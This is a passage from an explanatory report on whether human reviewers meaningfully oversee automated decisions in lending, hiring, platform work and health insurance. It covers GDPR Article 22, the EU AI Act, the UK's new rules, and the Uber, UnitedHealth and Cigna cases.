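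The result is therefore compatible with officers ignoring the score, but also with officers using it to decide which applications to read early, or giving it some weight, while knowing that the difference between a 5 and a 7 may mean little. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also can't show whether the officers chose well, since admissions has no agreed right answer against which to count errors.

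The lender's reviewers work under very different conditions from the admissions officers, who had a rough signal and a full file, and were professionally expected to exercise judgement. The lender's software proposes refusal or approval, and reviewers have four minutes in which to disagree. A lender could still use the same method when its supplier offers two equally accurate versions of the software, by randomising which version's result each reviewer sees. If an applicant's chances of approval depended heavily on the version, the reviewers would be passing the software's arbitrary differences on to customers.

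### Recruitment tools in Britain

In March 2026, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on employers' use of software to choose among job applicants. It draws on evidence that more than 30 employers gave voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement, even though the results had serious effects on candidates.

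Many of these employers described their tools as support for human decisions, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, but the ICO's evidence suggested that the tools were often making the decisions in practice.

An employer could sincerely get this wrong. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter carefully reads the top 100. She makes real decisions about those 100 people and may reject many whom the software ranked highly. Her override rate would look healthy, but it would leave out the 900 applicants whom the software rejected without anyone reading their applications. The ICO tells employers that include meaningful human involvement at a hiring stage to apply it consistently to every candidate at that stage.

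The ICO's evidence came from employers who volunteered, and the ICO stresses that the work was neither an audit nor an investigation. Employers who expected criticism had a reason not to volunteer, so the problem could be more common among employers who didn't. The finding concerns whether people took part in decisions and doesn't establish how many candidates the software wrongly rejected.

Firms describe their own oversight much more favourably. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the effects of new guidance, cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they check its output. Sixty-seven per cent reported significant checking, and 2 per cent reported no oversight. These figures cover every use of AI, including many that don't affect anyone's job, so they don't contradict the recruitment findings. But an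 employer that calls its tool "decision support" would presumably also say in a survey that a person checks the results.

The same problem affects estimates of how common automated decisions are. In 2024, 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. The ICO assessment attributes the low figure partly to many firms classifying their systems as decision support, and infers that those systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment findings give reason to doubt that inference. If many employers misclassify their hiring tools, the true figure is probably higher.

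### What a low override rate means

An override rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the tool is good or the reviewer is inattentive, because very different combinations of error rate, catch rate and false override rate can produce the same rate. In the example below, two lenders each review 1,000 applications and override 10 recommendations.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
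| Errors that reviewers correct | 8 | 8 |
| Right results that reviewers spoil | 2 | 2 |
| Total overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 94 |

A manager who knows only that reviewers agreed with the software 99 per cent of the time cannot tell what share of its errors they catch. The same rate could come from a lender with a good tool and reviewers who catch 80 per cent of its errors, or from one with a poor tool and reviewers who catch 8 per cent.

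A high override rate is equally ambiguous. Allegheny's workers dismissed a third of flagged reports, which could have meant that they were ignoring good advice, but the results of the investigations made their behaviour look sensible, at least where the score was too low.

The easiest way to tell the two lenders apart is to examine cases that reviewers confirmed. At Lender A, 2 of the 990 confirmed results are wrong, and at Lender B, 92 are. If a senior employee judged 100 randomly chosen confirmed cases again, she would probably find no errors at A and about nine at B. At ten minutes per case, this would take her less than three working days. She shouldn't see the score or the earlier decision until she has finished, because either could anchor her. She will also make some mistakes, so the lender should check the original documents whenever she disagrees with the first reviewer.

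Checking a sample of confirmed cases won't reveal errors that nobody could spot from the file. The lender needs data on outcomes, such as missed payments or successful complaints, to find those. To learn about refused applicants, it could approve a small random share of borderline refusals and absorb the losses.

The lender should also store exactly what the software read and displayed in each case, so that it can do the kind of analysis that Allegheny's records allowed researchers to do. If the supplier repairs the payslip reader, the lender can run last year's applications through the repaired version and list everyone whose recommendation changes from refuse to approve. The share of those people whom reviewers had approved is a catch rate for real errors. Comparing it with the override rate for similar applicants whom the fault didn't affect would show whether reviewers had recognised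 the error or were just generous to that kind of applicant.

Logs of which documents reviewers open can show that a reviewer skipped a check. A reviewer who never opened a payslip can't have checked the salary against it. But opening the payslip doesn't prove that she read it. Review time is also an unreliable measure, because a quick decision may be sound if the case is easy, and staff rewarded for long reviews would soon leave files open while doing something else.

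Comparing reviewers who get applications at random from the same queue also helps. If one overrides the system on 4 per cent of several thousand applications and another on 0.2 per cent, the difference must come from the reviewers, because their applications are alike on average. The lender would still have to check their decisions to find out whose judgement was better.

None of these measures would identify a reviewer who knew that a recommendation was wrong and confirmed it anyway. The Polish statistics probably include many such decisions. To find such cases, the lender would have to survey its staff anonymously about how often they had confirmed a result they disagreed with, and why.

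## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The British employers who described their hiring tools as decision support had a legal reason to do so. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK has special rules for decisions made by software alone, and a firm can avoid those rules by adding a human reviewer. Adding a reviewer does not exempt a tool from the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of certain tools in addition to the firm's other duties. Some newer laws require a person to make certain decisions.

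### Decisions that software takes alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although the article is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if nobody complains.

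A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the result. It must also tell her that the decision is automated and give her meaningful information about the logic behind it. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

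A careless reviewer can leave the nurse worse off than no reviewer at all. If the lender refused her automatically on the ground that this was necessary for a contract, she could insist that a person look at her case, and that person would only have to open the payslip to see the mistake. If a reviewer confirms the refusal before the lender issues it, and the reviewer's four minutes count as real involvement, Article 22 doesn't apply and the nurse loses that right. She may lose the explanation too. The legal scholar Metikoš (2023) describes a continuing dispute about whether the right to information about a decision's logic covers only Article 22 decisions. The nurse could still ask the lender to correct inaccurate data, but she would first have to find out that it had misread her payslip.

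The exemption is also all or nothing. Once the lender's review is good enough to take a decision outside Article 22, improving it brings no further benefit under that article, so a lender that cares only about Article 22 has a reason to provide the least review a court would accept.

Lawmakers drew the line there for a sensible reason. If a competent person has really considered the nurse's application, the nurse has already had much of what the safeguards are meant to give her. But this reasoning holds only if courts refuse to count a reviewer who merely confirms results.

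### When a score is the decision

The leading case on credit scores is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German company that produced the score. SCHUFA sells lenders predictions of whether consumers will repay. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

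The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores. On that basis, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the CJEU left the German court to examine whether German law provided a valid one.

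The judgment doesn't define "strongly". If low scores almost always lead to refusal, that is good evidence that decisions depend on the score, but it doesn't show whether staff checked the file, and neither does a low override rate. If courts relied on agreement rates alone, a lender might encourage pointless overrides to make its reviewers look independent. Evidence of what the staff examined would be a better test.

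*SCHUFA* also concerned a score that one company sent to another. The nurse's lender instead runs software it bought, so it can't say that another company holds the relevant information about her case. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, argues that the Article 22 duty stays with the organisation that decides about the person, whoever built the tool. That is right for the lender, which can't pass the duty to its supplier by contract. But *SCHUFA* shows that an outside company can also owe the duty if it produces the scores itself and its customers depend on them.

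### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered nominal review more directly on 4 April 2023, in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and then two members of Uber's operational risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information.

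On paper, that is a better review procedure than the lender's, since two people had to agree and were told to consider more than what was on the screen. The court still found it inadequate for three of the four drivers because Uber didn't show what its staff had done. It found no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), Uber also gave no examples or numbers of cases in which its Kraków team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", and that the decisions were therefore solely automated. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' side, notes that this overturned the first court's finding.

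The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed the driver in person before the deactivation, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough.

A court can sensibly check whether the firm interviewed the driver, because a driver can explain an odd route or a cancelled trip. But an interview doesn't prove that the interviewer had an open mind, and a firm could hold interviews as a formality.

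BDK Advokati conclude that the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all relevant data. EU data-protection authorities use almost the same test in their guidelines on Article 22. Neither the guidelines nor the judgment sets a minimum time per case, but a lender whose logs showed ten-second reviews would find it hard to show that its staff had considered all the relevant data.

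Uber also argued that trade secrets justified withholding information about its anti-fraud software, but the court held that they did not justify a complete refusal. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a further ruling that October about Uber's failure to comply.

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case. Its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) says the software blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". The conduct took place from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber is appealing. Hennis reports that the company considers the fine disproportionate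 and says that people now take part in these decisions.

The regulator found that nobody had reviewed these decisions, so the fine gives firms little guidance on how much review is enough, although commentators have presented it as a warning against rubber-stamping. A fine of this size strengthens the case for adding a reviewer, but only rulings like the one in Amsterdam give firms a reason to let that reviewer do the job properly.

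### The British rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Erskine-Fox, describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles don't apply to decisions made before that date.

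A British lender may now refuse loans automatically without meeting one of the old exceptions, as long as it has a lawful basis for using the data and offers the required safeguards. It must tell the applicant about the decision, let her make representations, give her access to human intervention and allow her to contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data face tighter limits, which Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* describes as the more onerous part of the regime. Those limits would apply if the lender's software used the nurse's month in intensive care to explain her missed payments, because that is health data.

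This weakens the incentive for nominal review without removing it. A lender that uses only ordinary financial data no longer needs a reviewer to avoid a prohibition, so it can automate openly. But the safeguards cost money, because someone has to answer applicants who complain. A lender can still avoid these duties by arguing that a person was involved from the start. The incentive remains strongest for decisions that use sensitive data, where carelessness may do the most harm.

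The new articles also define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) now has nearly identical rules for the police. Under both sets of rules, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Credit scoring is profiling, so a lender must consider how much each refusal depended on the score. A reviewer who relies on a score may still be meaningfully involved.

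Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that declare what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to rule out reviews in which the employee can't see the underlying documents, or to accept a quick glance as meaningful involvement.

The police rules are unusual in allowing human review after a decision has taken effect. A force can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect may not know that this review has happened. It is better than no review, but it can't prevent harm in the meantime.

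On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO describes the new regime as "a right of challenge with safeguards". The consultation closed on 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expected the final version in the summer. It seems not to have appeared by early December 2026, so firms should treat the details as provisional. The earlier guidance remains available until the new guidance is final, although it explains an article that no longer applies.

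### What the AI Act asks of the supplier and the firm

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants, and many medical devices. A lender can't take its scoring software out of this category by adding a human reviewer. The Act exempts some tools that only prepare for or lightly support a human decision, but never one that profiles people, as credit scoring does.

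Article 14 is mainly about the supplier, who has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The supplier must build oversight measures into the tool where feasible, identify measures for the firm to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the tool must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
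- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names and describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The lender's supplier might show the figure the software read next to an image of the payslip, warn that the software often misreads certain formats, and include a button that changes "refuse" to "approve". A reviewer who saw only a score of 540 would struggle to interpret the result or notice a fault.

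Article 26 requires the lender to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Appointing a reviewer who lacks training, or whose manager forbids overrides, would not satisfy the article. The lender must also monitor how the tool works, tell the supplier about serious risks and suspend use when necessary. It must keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

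The division makes sense because only the lender can give its staff more than four minutes per case, and only the supplier can redesign a screen that hides the payslip data. But neither article sets a minimum review time or a required catch rate, so the reviewer's workload depends on what "support" and "effectively" mean. A lender that gave its reviewers training, authority and a good screen could argue that it had complied, even if it also gave them a hundred cases a day.

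The AI Act also doesn't generally require a person in the loop. A lender with only a supervisor on the loop may satisfy Article 14, if that supervision is enough for the risks involved. It would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR, because no person took part in the individual refusals. Conversely, a lender that trains its reviewers and gives them full authority, as Article 26 requires, may still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR if they confirm every score without looking at the file.

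The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database. The firm may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although the law can waive this for some police and border uses. If each person would catch 40 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 64 per cent. Their mistakes are probably related, because both look at the same two faces and know that the software found a match, so the real gain would be smaller.

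These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until the December 2027 date, Article 22 is the lender's main legal reason to provide real review.

### Can a law make people aware of a bias?

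Critics of the law's reference to automation bias point out that knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. The experiments mostly support them. Warning the European recruiters and bankers didn't make them less likely to follow a discriminatory tool, and the physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their training.

A supplier could respond to the Act by adding a banner that reads "Do not rely on this score alone". The reviewer would probably stop noticing it after a few days. If she then missed the nurse's payslip, the lender could point out that she had been warned. The provision would have done little to prevent the error, but it would have made it easier to blame her.

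Warning reviewers about automation bias could also make the results worse. The Act mentions over-reliance but not the rejection of good advice. Suppose 2 per cent of the lender's recommendations are wrong, and a forceful warning raises the share of these that reviewers catch from 40 to 50 per cent, but also raises the share of correct recommendations they override from 2 to 4 per cent. In 1,000 cases, reviewers would correct two more errors but override about 20 more correct recommendations. The lender would make about 18 more wrong decisions, even though its reviewers were more aware of automation bias.

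The criticism is weaker as an objection to Article 14 as a whole, because awareness is only one item on its list. A supplier also has to make effective oversight possible, and it could do this by asking the reviewer for the salary on the payslip before showing her the score. That would help whether or not she had heard of automation bias. The critics will be right if regulators accept training certificates and warning banners as proof of effective oversight. But the article's wording seems broad enough for regulators to ask suppliers and firms instead for catch rates and false override rates from tests with planted errors.

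### Decisions reserved for people on platforms

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who get work through companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. It avoids the main weakness of Article 22 by covering systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform can't escape most of the directive's rules by adding a human reviewer.

Article 10 requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful. There is no exception for consent or for what a contract requires. This rule would have prohibited Uber's automatic blocks, including the temporary ones. A platform that wants to be able to suspend a dangerous driver at night needs someone on duty to make the decision. The article doesn't define what it means for a human to "take" a decision, so the argument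 about symbolic review could start again under this law.

The directive does more than the AI Act to protect the reviewer. Platforms must have enough staff for effective oversight, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. They are also protected from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for this work. The Polish job-centre clerks who feared their supervisors had no such protection. The protection will do little against a manager who praises fast reviewers and quietly passes over slow ones, but an employee who loses her job after a series of overrides would have grounds for a legal claim.

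The platform must also look beyond single cases and evaluate, at least every two years, how its automated decisions affect workers, with the involvement of their representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or decisions that infringed workers' rights, it must take the steps needed to prevent such decisions in future, which may mean changing or abandoning the system.

Article 11 entitles the worker to an explanation of the decision and to a contact person who is competent to discuss it. If the decision is serious, the platform must also give her written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. She can then ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can't be corrected. The deadline for correction can therefore pass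 before the answer is due. A driver who asks for a review ten days after her suspension might get an answer on day 24, although the platform should have corrected an unlawful suspension by day 14.

Data-protection authorities enforce these rules where they concern personal data, and can impose fines of up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

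Most workers can't yet rely on these protections. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, but Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that only three of the 27, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, had done so by late November. Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft. About half of the other 24 were debating bills, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), though Simet also works for Human Rights Watch, so this is not an independent count. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) had reported in late October that no country had fully written the directive into law. A directive binds governments and generally can't be enforced directly against a private company, so a driver in Germany still has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

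### American laws that reserve decisions for people

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, but some states reserve particular decisions for people. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, not the software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Washington State has also passed a law on physician review.

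The California statute is more precise about the reviewer's competence and information than the European laws are. An insurer can't assign the review to a clerk with an override button, and the reviewer must consider facts about the individual patient. The requirement covers only refusals, so software may still approve treatment by itself. This makes sense because a wrong refusal can harm a patient, while a wrong approval mostly costs money. The rule also gives insurers a reason to automate approvals and spend their physicians' time on refusals. But the statute sets no minimum review time, so a physician who signs a hundred denials in an hour could claim to have considered each one, and a patient would need the insurer's logs to challenge that claim.

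California also passed a law in 2026 restricting firing decisions made by AI alone. Like Article 22, such a restriction raises the question of how much a manager has to do before a decision no longer counts as made by software alone.

The state's privacy regulations are more specific about the reviewer's role. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in areas such as employment and housing. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. As in Europe, the rules don't apply if a human is really involved in the decision. Uber learned from a court what European law required of its reviewers, but the state's regulations list the requirements. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January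 2027 to comply.

The table compares what each regime requires of the reviewer. None of them sets a minimum time per case.

| Regime | Authority | Competence | Time | Information | Timing of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, as regulators interpret it | Can change the decision | Competent to change it | No minimum | All relevant data | Before the decision, to keep it outside Article 22; on request afterwards if the firm automates under the contract or consent exception |
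| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Not spelled out; involvement must be "meaningful" | Not spelled out | No minimum | Not spelled out; the role of profiling counts in judging involvement | Before the decision, to keep it outside the rules; on request afterwards if automated |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | Necessary competence and training | No minimum; "necessary support" | The tool's abilities and limits, and help with interpreting its output | While the tool is in use; before any action for most remote biometric identification |
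| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Can override, with protection from reprisals | Necessary competence and training | No minimum per case; enough staff, and two weeks to answer a request | Not specified for the reviewer; the worker gets reasons | Before suspension or termination, and again on request |
| California, medical necessity | Only a clinician can deny, delay or change care | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | No minimum | Treating doctor's recommendation, medical history and individual circumstances | Before care is denied, delayed or changed |
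| California, privacy regulations | Can make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret the output | No minimum | The output and other relevant information | Before the decision, to keep it outside the rules |

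## Court cases and the division of liability between reviewer, firm and supplier

A regulator can fine a firm for poor human oversight, but the fine goes to the state. Someone harmed by a reviewed decision usually has to sue for compensation and show which of the people and companies involved was legally responsible. Few such cases have reached trial. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, an American case about health insurance, has not reached trial, but the filings from both sides show how such a dispute works.

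### What nH Predict estimates and who acted on it

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the public insurance programme for older Americans. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of American insurers, reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and other patients sued on behalf of everyone in the same position.

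Their case concerns nH Predict, a tool developed by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, then estimates how long the patient will need care and gives a target discharge date. UnitedHealth's lawyers, in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), add that it estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much help she will need at home and how likely she is to return to hospital.

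A predicted length of stay becomes a recommendation to stop paying only if staff treat the predicted date as the end of the patient's entitlement. If similar patients went home after 16 days on average, many of them stayed longer, and staff can't tell from the average whether this patient can safely leave on day 17.

Care coordinators and medical directors handled these cases. The roughly 2,000 coordinators are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals who deal with patients and nursing homes. They may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and the only staff who can deny coverage.

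According to UnitedHealth, the coordinators use nH Predict to help plan a patient's discharge, for example by arranging care at home, and to help choose the date of the next review. The company says the medical directors then apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. It also says they have never relied on it to refuse care in advance, and that coordinators stopped using it for advance requests in May 2023. UnitedHealth's evidence includes declarations from two witnesses who have not yet been questioned at trial.

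The patients allege that the tool made the decisions in practice. They cite an investigation by STAT, a health news outlet, which reported that staff had a target of keeping nursing facility stays within 1 per cent of the length nH Predict projected. They also allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections, even when a patient needed more care. Nobody has proved these allegations in court.

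For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a coordinator could hardly ever have approved an extra day without missing it. If it applied to the average of many patients, she could have given one patient an extra week, but she would then have needed others to go home early, whatever their own doctors thought.

Even on UnitedHealth's account, the tool could have affected who lost coverage. Suppose two patients have the same needs, but nH Predict projects 12 days of care for one and 20 for the other. If their coordinators schedule reviews for those dates, the first patient could be denied coverage eight days sooner, even though the physician who decides may never see the prediction. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement, so how often this happened depends on how often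 they followed the projections.

### Why the surviving claims are about a contract

The patients brought seven claims, including unfair competition and insurance bad faith. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of them in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) because the federal Medicare Act overrides most state law on these plans. He allowed the other two to continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty to deal fairly under that contract.

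UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". Tunheim could use these documents to consider whether the company had kept that promise, without deciding whether its denials met federal standards. He later confirmed that the claims cover only breaches of the plan's terms.

Patients normally have to finish Medicare's appeals process before they can sue, and none of these patients had done so. Tunheim waived the requirement because the patients alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever someone won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the final stage, so that no case could reach a court. He had to treat these allegations as true at that point in the lawsuit.

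The patients must now prove who made the decisions, but they needn't prove that the decisions were medically wrong. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes one of their proposed measures of loss as the extra premium that members paid for a review process they didn't get. On that theory, even a patient whose denial was medically correct could recover some money. In August 2026, UnitedHealth sought permission to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to second-guess prices filed with a regulator.

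The promise doesn't explain what it takes to "make" a decision, and nurses and therapists are clinical staff too. If a physician signed a denial after glancing at the predicted date, UnitedHealth could argue that the physician had made the decision, and the patients could reply that he had only recorded it. The Amsterdam judges who called Uber's review symbolic were interpreting a statute, whereas the question here is what a member would reasonably have understood from the plan.

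This kind of protection is also easy to remove. If an insurer rewrites its plan to mention software, or to leave out who decides, future members have less to sue over. Similarly, a lender that tells customers "a member of our team considers every application" should check that this is true, because it may have to prove it.

### The "90 per cent error rate"

The patients claim that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict was wrong 90 per cent of the time. They base the figure on their allegation that over 90 per cent of denials were reversed when patients challenged them. They make that allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they expect to prove but don't know first-hand.

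The complaint also alleges that roughly 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal against 200 of them, and 180 appeals succeed. The 90 per cent reversal rate provides no information about the other 99,800 denials, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if all the others were right, to 99.98 per cent, if they were all wrong.

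The 0.2 per cent is also doubtful, because it comes from a study of marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. About 12 per cent of those denials were appealed and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed roughly one denial in ten. The share that deserved reversal could be much higher, since many people are too ill or too confused by the process to appeal. But people with good cases are also more likely to appeal, so the success rate of 80 or 90 per cent can't be applied to the denials that went unchallenged.

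A reversal doesn't always show that the first decision was wrong. The patient may have got worse, or her doctor may have sent better records. The insurer may also have decided that paying was cheaper than continuing, and the patients themselves allege that UnitedHealth pays late-stage claims to end the process.

Finally, the figure covers final denials, which a physician had at least signed, so it measures the combined result of the tool and the staff. It also leaves out approvals. To estimate how often denials were wrong, independent physicians would have to reassess a random sample of them, including those that nobody appealed.

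The reversal rate is still relevant evidence. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators examined appealed denials of stays in skilled nursing facilities and found that plans had overturned 97 per cent of those naviHealth had processed. An insurer whose denials are repeatedly overturned on appeal has good reason to examine the denials that patients did not appeal.

### What the order of 9 March 2026 opened

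Companies being sued in the United States must hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. UnitedHealth wanted to limit discovery mostly to the use of nH Predict in place of physicians. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a magistrate judge allowed much wider discovery, with some exceptions.

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What the judge refused |
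|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on how it works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions; the developers' names | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care, back to November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
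| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and its members' names; government investigations into AI in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Money | Savings that UnitedHealth expected on this care when it bought naviHealth | General figures for revenue and profit |

Staff records, such as bonus schemes or warning letters, may matter most because they might show whether a nurse felt free to approve a 17th day when nH Predict projected 16. The source code could explain how the tool arrived at 16, but not whether the nurse felt free to exceed it. UnitedHealth's description of the tool as a guide would be much more credible if coordinators regularly exceeded the projections and still got good evaluations. If the company marked them down for it, a court would have reason to doubt that the clinicians were making the decisions.

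The review board's papers could help UnitedHealth if they show that it looked for signs that staff were following the tool too closely, or the plaintiffs if they show that it was warned and did nothing.

The judge also allowed documents from 2017 onwards, so that the patients can compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after it began using the tool. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) already relies on one such comparison, citing a Senate investigation in which UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. But naviHealth took over the management of these cases in July 2019, the same month that UnitedHealth began using nH Predict for them. The rise could have come from the tool, from new staff with stricter instructions, or from both, and those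 years also include the pandemic.

The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone with the same claim as a class. Under the timetable in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Cigna's batches

The insurer Cigna faces a related lawsuit in California over a system called PxDx, which checks whether the code for a test or treatment matches a diagnosis that Cigna accepts for it. When the codes didn't match, a Cigna doctor signed the denial. ProPublica found in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The patients allege that the doctors signed denials in batches and, according to a summary on JD Supra, without opening patients' files.

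Cigna has described PxDx as simple sorting software that uses no AI and speeds up payment. It has also pointed out that the checks come after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care, but that doesn't help a patient who then receives the bill. Whether the software uses AI makes little difference to the complaint, because a list of matching codes can replace a doctor's judgement as completely as a model trained on six million patients.

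UnitedHealth says that its physicians assess every patient individually, so the patients have to show that nH Predict controlled the result. In the Cigna case, doctors did sign denials, and the central question for the court is whether signing in bulk was the medical review that Cigna owed its members. A doctor can't have considered anything particular to the patient in 1.2 seconds, although some mismatched codes no doubt deserve a refusal and might not take long to confirm.

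On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff 2026, Law360). They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. Unless the court approves the class, the case covers only the people who brought it. The request doesn't establish that Cigna did anything wrong.

A uniform process would help the patients' case, because all 3 million claims would then raise the same question, which supports a single lawsuit. UnitedHealth says that physicians reviewed each patient individually. If they did, the company probably kept its promise, and it can also argue that thousands of separate judgements don't belong in one lawsuit. A firm whose reviewers check decisions in name only therefore risks a much larger case than one whose reviewers sometimes make mistakes.

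### The reviewer

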